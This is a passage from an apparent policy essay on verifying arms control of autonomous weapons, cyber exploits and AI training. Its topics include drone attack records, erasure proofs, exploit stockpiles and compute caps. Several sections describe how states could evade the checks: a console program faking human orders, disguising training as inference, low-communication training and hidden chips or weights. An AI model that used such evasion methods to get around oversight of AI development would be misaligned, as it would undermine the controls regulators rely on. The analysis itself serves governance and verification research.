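Inspectors need to open only a small random sample of the records. Suppose a state has recorded 10,000 attacks, and the records of 100 would show that nobody ordered the shot. By the sampling formula used for stockpiles, inspectors who opened about 295 records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 100. But sampling the records cannot reveal an attack by a drone that never had a box to record it, just as sampling a stockpile cannot reveal shells hidden elsewhere.

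### One complaint, from allegation to finding

In a hypothetical case, country A complains that on 3 May a drone belonging to country B destroyed three of A's army lorries in six seconds, too fast for anyone to have chosen each target. A submits pieces of a missile and a video with a reliable clock. B replies that its operator selected every lorry.

The treaty organisation accepts the complaint, because Altmann lists suspiciously fast reactions among the grounds for a challenge. It already holds the identifiers from B's glass boxes, which its inspectors copied in June. B says which drone and console it used, and the missile's serial number confirms the drone. The entries for that minute are:

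| Lorry | Order at the console | Launch detected on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14:32:07 | 14:32:09 |
| Second | 14:32:10 | 14:32:12 |
| Third | None | 14:32:15 |

In November the organisation requests the records. Their hashes match, so B has not altered the records since the boxes sealed them. The console video shows the operator marking the first two lorries and firing at each, but doing nothing to the third.

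B now says that she did order the third shot but the radio link failed. The inspectors reject this explanation. The console's box stores each order locally before it goes over the link, so a broken link could not have erased the order. The drone's data show that its software moved to the third lorry after the second launch and fired.

The organisation finds that B complied in the first two strikes and broke the rule in the third. It cannot yet tell whether the cause was a fault or a hidden autonomous mode, so it checks whether each launch of B's other drones of the same type matches an order. One launch without an order among several hundred would suggest a malfunction, while dozens would suggest a deliberate policy.

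Other evidence would have led to other findings:

| What the organisation might have found | What it could conclude |
|---|---|
| Three orders and three matching records | Someone ordered each strike, though perhaps without much thought |
| One order covering all three lorries | It depends on whether the treaty lets a person approve a group of targets |
| A record that does not match its hash | B has altered or corrupted the record, which does not by itself show who chose the target |
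| No launch in any of B's boxes | The drone had no working box, or belonged to somebody else |
| A refusal to hand over the records | B has broken its duty to cooperate; other states must judge why |

The scheme would be weakest if B had installed a program at the console that issued orders while an operator sat with her hands on the controls. The hashes would match, and every order would precede its launch. Inspectors might notice that she always reacted implausibly fast, but B could add a delay, giving up some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Proof would then most likely come from an insider.

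### Evidence from the battlefield

Investigators can examine a battlefield without the accused state's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes examining how drones behave and what remains of them. Ukraine and Russia have fielded more than a million drones and lose many of them, so investigators have plenty to examine.

They would start with behaviour. A human team could hardly coordinate hundreds of drones that change course together as the situation changes. Altmann similarly suggests counting the independent groups within a swarm and asking how many operators they would need. Large numbers alone prove little, because an army can program drones to follow fixed routes.

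Investigators would then open the wreckage. Flight logs, images and video may show what the drone did before it crashed. Kallenborn would treat the lack of any means of receiving instructions as strong evidence that the drone acted autonomously. He would also treat the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have, but Mittelsteadt's point about ordinary processors shows that this goes too far for small drones. A drone may also contain autonomous software that nobody used in the attack.

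Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and the enemy usually recovers the wreckage and has a motive to tamper with it. It can be hard to establish what a drone did. For example, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

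Forensic evidence would be more useful combined with sealed records. A wreck without a glass box would show that a state had kept some drones outside the system, which the records alone could not reveal.

### The Iran deal's ban on computer models

At least one arms control agreement has included a ban on software. Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), covers activities that could help Iran design a bomb. The text, attached to the UN Security Council resolution *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), forbids "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Section T also bans certain detonators and high-speed cameras unless the Joint Commission, a body made up of the deal's parties, approves a non-nuclear use, but it makes no such exception for the computer models.

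Supporters saw an advantage in banning the work outright. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) argued that any sign of the banned work would be a serious breach, so governments confronting Iran would not have to argue about its intentions. Albright and Heinonen's *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal* (2017) was more critical of how the IAEA applied the section, but agreed that the section closed a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

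But Section T did not mention inspectors or require Iran to declare anything. "Our tools are limited," the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters in September 2017 (VietNamNet, *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, 2017). He said Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, told reporters that the agency had no mandate for inspections under Section T, according to the news agency TASS. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed.

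*There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) defended the arrangement. Blanc pointed out that the deal made the IAEA responsible for monitoring all of Iran's nuclear commitments, and that the agency reportedly believed its existing powers covered 90 to 95% of the work under Section T. For the rest, it could use the deal's special procedure for demanding access to suspicious sites, military or civilian. The agency's technical managers reportedly also wanted Iran to declare past work and the parties to agree on specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc opposed a fixed list of specifications because Iran might treat it as permission for anything just below the limits.

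Blanc had the better argument about the agency's legal authority. But the right to enter a building is more useful for finding detonators than code. Under the special procedure, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request for access, the Joint Commission had another seven to advise, and Iran had three more to comply. Uranium can leave traces that survive that 24-day delay, but someone can move a computer model out of the building in minutes. In practice the clause depended on intelligence services and informants, as Brookings partly accepted when it said inspections would follow evidence of illicit work.

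*Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers, studied 157 of them closely, and concluded that Iran was probably violating the ban on computer models under the cover of civilian research. The papers do suggest that Iran had people with relevant skills. But the study's summary describes modelling of materials and reactions that "may be relevant" to a weapon, and the clause bans only models that simulate a nuclear explosive device. The same physics has civilian and conventional military uses, so even with this evidence and a flat prohibition, somebody still had to decide what a particular program was for.

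### Can such limits be verified?

Altmann reports that a US government commission on AI concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research into ways of verifying future agreements. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, made a similar case in 2026. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but no comparable method can show in advance whether an advanced AI model will make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. Research into the inner workings of such models has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

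Gubrud replies that inspectors can verify human control of each attack without predicting what a machine would do by itself. This answers the objection if the rule governs how weapons are used. It does not help with an AI system that advises commanders, because a person may give every order while following the machine's bad advice.

It also offers weak protection against breakout. A state could obey the rule in small conflicts, secretly prepare an autonomous mode, and switch it on across its whole fleet on the first day of a major war. Inspectors could use the records to prove the violation months later, if the state still let them in. Gubrud and Altmann respond that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which is hard to hide. They may be right about large coordinated swarms, but a test of a single drone can look like a piloted flight. They limit their confidence to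 weapons used against people and "nonstrategic military targets", and call for stronger measures where the strategic balance is at stake.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about a ban on possessing an autonomous mode, but too pessimistic about a rule that a person must order each attack. Such a rule could deter a government that expects to fight limited wars and cares about its reputation, though it would do little to reassure a state that fears a surprise attack by thousands of drones.

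Much of this is still at the design stage. In 2024 Altmann judged that the scheme could check compliance with adequate certainty, but that the glass boxes, the algorithms and the links to the treaty organisation still needed development and testing. He also called for a systematic study of how states might cheat and how to counter it. Researchers could begin in simulation, but hardware trials would need governments to take part. He suggested that states could also start without a treaty, by depositing the hashes of their attack records with an intermediary they trust. If a state were accused, it could release the record and the intermediary could confirm that it was the original.

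## Destroying a weapon that can be copied

Watching a state delete a file proves much less than watching it cut up a missile, because the state may have kept a copy of the file. Three kinds of weapon consist largely of files. A cyber weapon usually contains an exploit, a program that breaks into a computer through a flaw in its software. Targeting software lets a drone or missile recognise what to attack. Model weights hold what an AI system has learned and let it run. A state that gives up such a weapon can erase the devices that hold it, destroy the hardware, fix the flaw it exploits so that it no longer works, or surrender what it needs to run or rebuild the weapon.

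### Erasing a device

An inspector cannot simply ask a computer whether it has erased a program, because that program may be what answers her. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed making the device fill its memory with something else:

1. The inspector sends the device random data exactly as large as its writable memory.
2. A small program in the device's read-only memory writes this data over everything else.
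3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector compares it with what she sent.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room to keep anything else.

To save time, the device can send back a short checksum instead. Perito and Tsudik's checksum requires a key, which is the last part of the data. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, so it must have stored everything that came before. An ordinary hash would not prove this, because the device could compute it as the data arrived, without storing any of it.

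One test of this method filled all 644 kilobytes of memory on a wireless sensor. The sensor's radio received about 11,000 bytes per second, so filling the memory took about 59 seconds, and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds. At one gigabyte per second, a server with 100 terabytes of storage would take about 28 hours to fill.

Perito and Tsudik also suggest computing the checksum over a sample of the memory. If hidden material occupies 1% of 5,120 blocks, a check of 512 blocks has about a 99.4% chance of finding it. (The paper prints 99.94%, but its formula gives the lower figure.) If the material fits in one block, the chance is only 10%. A 128-byte block can hold the key to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere, so an arms inspector should check every block.

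Even a perfect result covers only one device, and it depends on that device having no outside help, since a second computer could store the random data and work out the reply. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) notes that all software-based methods up to 2019 assumed such isolation. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that newer methods work even when the device can reach a helper, provided the link is slow. Inspectors could also put the device in a shielded room.

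Altered hardware is a more serious problem. Perito and Tsudik wanted to protect an honest owner from malicious software and assumed that nobody had modified the device. In arms control, the owner is the suspect and has had years to add a hidden memory chip.

Ordinary storage can also retain data that its owner meant to delete. A flash drive moves data internally and may leave old copies in blocks that the computer can no longer address. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) concludes that a proper check must search those blocks too, and then clear the drive's temporary memory. The most reliable check is to read every physical block, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) rejects this as far too slow and expensive for normal use. An arms inspector might do it for a few machines, but not for all the machines in an army.

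### Destroying the hardware

Shredding a drive avoids most of these difficulties because it also destroys the spare blocks and any hidden chips inside, but it leaves copies on other machines intact.

In July 2013 the British government pressed the Guardian newspaper to destroy its copies of the secret files Edward Snowden had leaked. Staff destroyed the computers in the basement with drills and angle grinders while technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. The technicians could be sure that nobody would read those drives again, but the newspaper had already told the government that it had copies abroad, and it continued reporting the story from New York.

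### Why nobody can certify that the last copy is gone

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses a safe to explain the problem. Alice locks a document in a safe and gives the safe to Bob, but keeps the key. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows he cannot read the document even if he obtains the key later. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, he can return or delete it but keep a copy, which he can decrypt if he gets the key.

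Their solution relies on quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. Alice stores random bits in single particles, using one of two encodings for each without telling Bob which. Measuring a particle the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys the bit it held. Alice scrambles her message with the bits in the first encoding and keeps a record of the bits in the second. To delete the message, Bob measures every particle the way that suits the second encoding and sends her the results. If they match her record, he has almost certainly destroyed the bits he would need to unscramble the message.

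Suppose Bob tries to cheat by measuring 20 particles in the way that suits the first encoding. About half of them are in the second encoding, and for those he can only guess the answer Alice expects. He therefore has a one in four chance of an error on each particle, and the chance that he makes no errors is (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%. The full scheme tolerates some errors from noisy equipment and adds a step that makes the few bits Bob might keep useless to him.

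The original scheme needs a new key for every message, and each key must be at least as long as the message (*Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model*, 2026). *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended the idea to reusable keys, and to a version in which the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum data. But these schemes protect a message only until the recipient decrypts it. An army that uses a targeting program has already decrypted it and can copy it like any other file. Certified deletion therefore cannot prove that an army has destroyed a program it already uses, though it might one day suit software that one state deposits with another for safekeeping.

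### Deletion under oath

Regulators have had to accept less than mathematical proof of destruction. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had obtained from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. The company was bankrupt and had not answered the FTC's complaint.

Everalbum was still operating when the FTC issued an order against it in 2021. The company ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other organisations. The FTC gave it 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2023 the FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms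 developed from them.

The FTC therefore relied on the companies' word, backed by the threat of prosecution and fines and the chance that an employee would report a lie. This is reasonable within one country, but a government that makes a false declaration to another faces no comparable court and may imprison the employee who exposes it. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, also said it had already released a new model trained without the customers' photos. The order made it delete an old model, but it kept its engineers and their methods.

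### Fixing the flaw

An exploit works only while its target has the flaw it uses. If the state that holds the exploit reports the flaw to the software's maker, and the maker issues a patch, every copy stops working against patched systems, including stolen copies and copies that inspectors never found. Outsiders can check the result by trying the exploit on a patched machine.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue for breaking into Windows computers, and reportedly used it for more than five years. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, apparently after a warning from the NSA. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Patched machines were safe from the exploit, but many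 owners had not installed the patch.

Disclosure also leaves part of a cyber weapon intact. The code that does the damage, for example by sabotaging a turbine, can often be attached to another exploit. A state that discloses ten exploits may also be keeping another forty secret.

### How long exploits last

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of about 200 exploits from a private collection. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the underlying flaw became public. About a quarter survived for a decade or more and another quarter for less than 18 months, according to The Intercept (2017). After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws. On those figures, if a state disclosed 100 exploits, few of the disclosures would also deprive a rival of a weapon.

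The study's sample was small and came from one source. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secret stockpiles worry that rivals will find the same flaws and keep them secret. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put an exploit's average life closer to one year.

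AI has since made flaws much easier to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (Sims) describes a seven-person security firm that reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025, then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks in 2026.

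It is less clear whether two searchers now find the same flaws. If they usually do, a secret exploit will soon become public without any treaty. The evidence is mixed:

- Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on its Chrome browser, an AI system and an older program that tests software with automatically generated inputs. Over six months the AI found 45 vulnerabilities and the older program 37, with a 25% overlap. Separate experiments put the potential overlap nearer 60%.
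- A security firm gave three AI models the same code. Only one of 121 potential flaws turned up in all three sets of results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. The firm ran each model only once, on three small packages, and many of the findings were unconfirmed.
- AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions*, a newsletter article, reports that two teams using different models found the same serious flaws in the programming language PHP within days of each other.

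Stockpiled exploits probably expire sooner than they did in 2017, though none of these studies measured how long exploits now last. A shorter life need not mean a smaller stockpile, because the number of working exploits a state holds is roughly the number it finds each year multiplied by their average life in years. A team that finds 20 a year, each lasting 6.9 years, will hold about 138. If AI cuts the average life to one year but raises the number found to 200 a year, the team will hold about 200.

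Disclosure has also become riskier for people who patch slowly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Turning a flaw into an exploit used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, but AI can do it in hours, according to Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*. After the PHP flaws became public, some operators took their websites offline because they feared they could not patch in time. Hendrix and Faler also describe a series of outages in November that suggests rushed patches are breaking systems. A state disclosing a large stockpile would therefore do better to release it in stages, starting with flaws in products whose makers can update them quickly.

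### Comparing stockpiles in secret

States could begin with the exploits they have in common. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that finds these without revealing the rest. Each state describes its exploits in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the product and the faulty function. The states' computers then run a joint encrypted calculation that reports only the matches.

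The reasoning is that an exploit loses much of its value to a state once a rival also has it. The rival may have protected its own systems and could use the exploit against that state. Both states then have a reason to report the flaw to the manufacturer.

Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that the system could miss a match if two states describe the same flaw differently, or report a false one if they describe different flaws identically. States can also choose not to enter their best exploits. If rediscovery is as rare as RAND found, there will be few matches, and the exploits known to only one state, which are the most useful for a surprise attack, will remain secret. The system is a modest disarmament measure, but states could try it without inspectors or much mutual trust.

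### Taking away chips, data and staff

No defence against targeting software is equivalent to a patch. An army can camouflage its tanks, but the software's owner can retrain it on pictures of the camouflaged tanks. There is also no patch against a set of model weights. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers, and Meta could not recall the copies.

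States can instead remove the hardware that the file needs to run. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, but running it at a useful speed requires expensive chips. The state could surrender some of these chips and let inspectors monitor the rest. This would work best for the largest models. A small targeting program may run on the ordinary processor of a cheap drone, so removing large computers would not affect it.

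Deleting a model's weights would give more assurance if nobody had been able to copy them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using strong security to keep weights inside one closely monitored data centre. If these controls were in place from the first day of training, inspectors could reasonably conclude that destroying the copies inside had eliminated the model. If the controls were added later, inspectors could not rule out an earlier copy. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which may be the best way to learn of such a copy.

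Training data can be copied just as weights can, although an army would have to collect new data as its enemies changed their equipment. Staff are harder to replace than data, and governments have paid weapons scientists to do other work. After the Soviet collapse, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that funded civilian projects for tens of thousands of weapons scientists. The centre gave the scientists less reason to sell their skills abroad, but they kept their weapons expertise.

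| Weapon | What would disarm every copy | What inspectors could confirm | How the owner could rearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Patching the systems it targets | It fails against the patched version | Find another flaw, in hours to months |
| Targeting software on a small drone | Nothing practical | The drones they tested no longer carry it | Reload a hidden copy |
| Weights of a large AI model | Nothing, once a copy has escaped | The known data centres no longer run it | Combine a hidden copy with enough undeclared chips |

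### Uninventing a weapon

In a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nobody can uninvent a weapon. They argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. American designers told them that even the laboratories' computer programs depended on the judgement of experienced users. If design and testing stopped for long enough, those people would retire without successors, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb.

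Historical evidence gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949, although much of that time went on producing the plutonium. The United States also had difficulty remaking Fogbank, a warhead material, because it had largely forgotten the production method. However, in 1964 an American weapons laboratory began an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work, but they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit skill is needed for building.

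Software weakens the argument because a program preserves much of its author's skill in a form that others can use. The makers of WannaCry did not need to know how to discover the flaw behind EternalBlue. Models that find flaws and write exploits weaken the argument further, since they can also produce new weapons. Ablon, in slides on the RAND study, noted that each exploit developer had a distinct set of skills, so a team that lost one person could once have lost a whole line of work. A model can now supply at least some of those skills, though experts disagree about the extent. The lead developer of the file transfer tool curl told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to use.

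Cyber weapons still need upkeep, because their targets keep changing. RAND estimated in a separate report that keeping at least five of them working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. Mobile phones receive minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. Any of these updates might disable an exploit. A state that dismissed its developers and kept only their exploits would therefore lose much of its arsenal within a few years. If it also kept a model that could write new exploits, it might have little need for the developers.

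## Verifying limits on AI systems that have not been trained

Before an AI system is trained, inspectors can examine only plans, data, code and computer chips. After training, the model is a file, and nobody can certify that its owner has deleted every copy. Proposals to ban or cap advanced AI therefore focus on training, which for the largest models uses thousands of specialised chips for months.

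To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Developers usually refine the model afterwards in a stage called post-training. Inference is the everyday use of the model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs use enough power for outsiders to notice, governments can deny people the chips, and computing operations can be counted. The chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory those chips need.

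Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the leading AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips. New training methods may also let several distant data centres train a model together.

### The arithmetic of a compute limit

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a government wants to carry out a run of that size in 100 days. Each of its chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40% of its capacity. As 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips it needs is:

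5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so this run would need about 145 megawatts. They think satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The table shows what happens if training efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

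| Years after signing | Threefold: FLOP needed | Threefold: chips for 100 days | Sixfold: FLOP needed | Sixfold: chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 670 |

If the compute needed to train a forbidden model falls threefold or sixfold a year, then after two years a developer could lawfully train one under a fixed threshold, using a ninth or a thirty-sixth of the permitted compute. Even perfect inspections would find no violation. To keep banning the same capability, states would have to lower the limit every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection. At the sixfold rate, the training run would need only about 4 megawatts by the second year, too little for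 satellites to detect reliably.

Faster chips would reduce these numbers further, and a government willing to wait 400 days could use a quarter as many chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models.

### Calls for a ban and draft treaties

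In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but they did not. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers. The statement included no method for checking compliance.

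Draft treaties have tried to fill that gap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other proposals. Some would allow the largest models only in a joint international laboratory, and some would add a higher threshold that nobody could cross. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets separate limits for training and post-training. The last column below applies the calculation above to each threshold.

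| Proposed or existing rule | FLOP | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins (2025 superintelligence draft) | 10^22 | 3 |
| Ban on post-training of existing models (same draft) | 10^23 | 29 |
| Only a joint laboratory may go further (Bilge) | 10^23 | 29 |
| Ban on training (2025 superintelligence draft) | 10^24 | 290 |
| Only a multinational consortium may go further (Miotti and Wasil) | 10^24 | 290 |
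| Extra duties for developers, but no ban (EU AI Act) | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Nobody may go further (Bilge) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 |

The 2025 draft is only partly a preventive ban, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed limit. The drafters accept that they cannot stop people using models whose weights are already public, but think states could prevent large modifications to them. That seems optimistic, because 29 chips could reach the post-training limit in 100 days. The draft could work only if inspectors already knew where almost every AI chip was.

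### Tracking chips and checking what they do

Scher and Thiergart organise their mechanisms around three goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of how long the main mechanisms would take to prepare.

| Mechanism | What it would show | Access it needs | Preparation time |
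|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, inspections and cameras | Declared chips are where the owner says | Entry to data centres | Under a year |
| Timed signals between chips and distant servers | Each chip's approximate location | Remote contact with chips whose secret keys are secure | 2–4 years |
| Cutting off the power | The chips are doing nothing | Checks on power supplies | Under a year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily train one model together | Cables and cameras, but no code | Under a year |
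| Power and network "signatures" | The chips are still doing an approved job | Code at the start, then sensors | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The work happened as declared | Code, data and weights in a jointly trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Guard processor sealed in with each chip | The chip is obeying agreed rules | Temporary physical access to fit it | 2–5 years |
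| Chips designed only for inference | The chips are of little use for training | Checks on design and manufacture | 1–4 years |
| Matching hashes inside a protected part of the chip | The tested model is the one in use | Limited access through secure hardware | 1–4 years |

The limits on data flow rely on a difference between training and inference. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates to its weights, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups.

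Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each set of corrections fills 140 gigabytes. Over a link carrying one megabyte per second, one exchange would take about 39 hours, and 10,000 exchanges about 44 years. But in 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small models with about 500 times less communication. If their method worked at this scale, the 10,000 exchanges would take about 32 days. The limits might also block legitimate uses that send a lot of data, such as generating video.

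Signatures work like the radiation sensor suggested for drones, except that inspectors would first read the code to confirm that the recorded pattern came from an approved job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a government could make training resemble inference if it accepted a loss of speed of about 20%.

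Governments that need verification soon would therefore have to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart repeatedly point out that access can replace missing technology. An inspector who can read the code and watch a model being tested can verify the model without a secure chip, though few governments would give a rival that much access.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large hidden supply of chips. A cheat will target the weakest check. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

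Security features inside the chips, such as secure boot and signed certificates of the code they have run, would give the most detailed view. Inspectors could read the certificates remotely, but they would have to trust the chip. That trust is hard to justify at present, as Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and AMD. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

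In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated meters built into chips as needing research. It cited estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years. If training efficiency tripled every year, the run in the example would need only about 340 chips by the end of the shorter period.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. They could expose an undeclared training run in a known data centre. Fitting them requires access to the networking equipment, and the most thorough version requires manufacturers to redesign that equipment. The taps also reveal little if the data are encrypted and the owner withholds the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler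 device that monitors the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, but in June 2026 the device was still a schematic design.

Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use and temperature. If a data centre draws far more power than its declared work should need, it may also be doing undeclared work. The sensors can be fitted to existing equipment, with one per chip or, for less precise readings, one per rack of servers. Power meters already exist, but nobody has published their false alarm rate for detecting training. Inspectors would also have to re-run samples of the declared work, usually in a separate data centre that both sides trust.

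Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project might employ far fewer people, especially if AI takes over more of the research.

Interviews require access to the same employees but do not depend on anyone volunteering information. Inspectors would look for contradictions between the employees' accounts. Interviews, too, could begin quickly, although a well-prepared team might lie convincingly.

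National intelligence agencies are already at work, and can recruit informants, intercept messages and search for hidden data centres without the other government's permission. But other countries may find the agencies' evidence hard to check, as the search for Iraq's weapons showed.

Suppose each layer has a 40% chance of detecting a violation. Six independent layers would together have a 95% chance. The three that rely on people would have a 78% chance, but only 40% if one small, loyal team could defeat all three in the same way. The last two figures are more relevant to an agreement that had to start in 2026, because the technical layers are not ready.

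### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on controlling declared chips. Two contain no specific measure for finding hidden chips. Yet finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings.

The research group Epoch AI located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. One per cent of the world total is about 202,000 chips, more than enough for a 145,000-chip training run.

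New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could control declared and newly made chips even at lower thresholds, if necessary by shutting down data centres or halting production. They assess only technical feasibility. A government might accept such measures in an emergency, but using them for routine enforcement would be very expensive.

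### How far chips resemble uranium

International inspectors rely largely on accounting for uranium and enrichment plants to check that states are not building nuclear weapons. "Compute accounting" would apply the same idea to AI chips, which are similarly scarce. A data centre's operator would show what its chips had done and prove that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden training run.

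The figures would never match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest owner could overstate how much the chips repeated to hide other work. Inspectors faced a similar problem when they tried to reconstruct South Africa's uranium production.

Chips are in one respect easier to control than enriched uranium. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built enrichment plants, but no country could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today. That advantage will shrink if older or simpler chips become sufficient to train the restricted systems.

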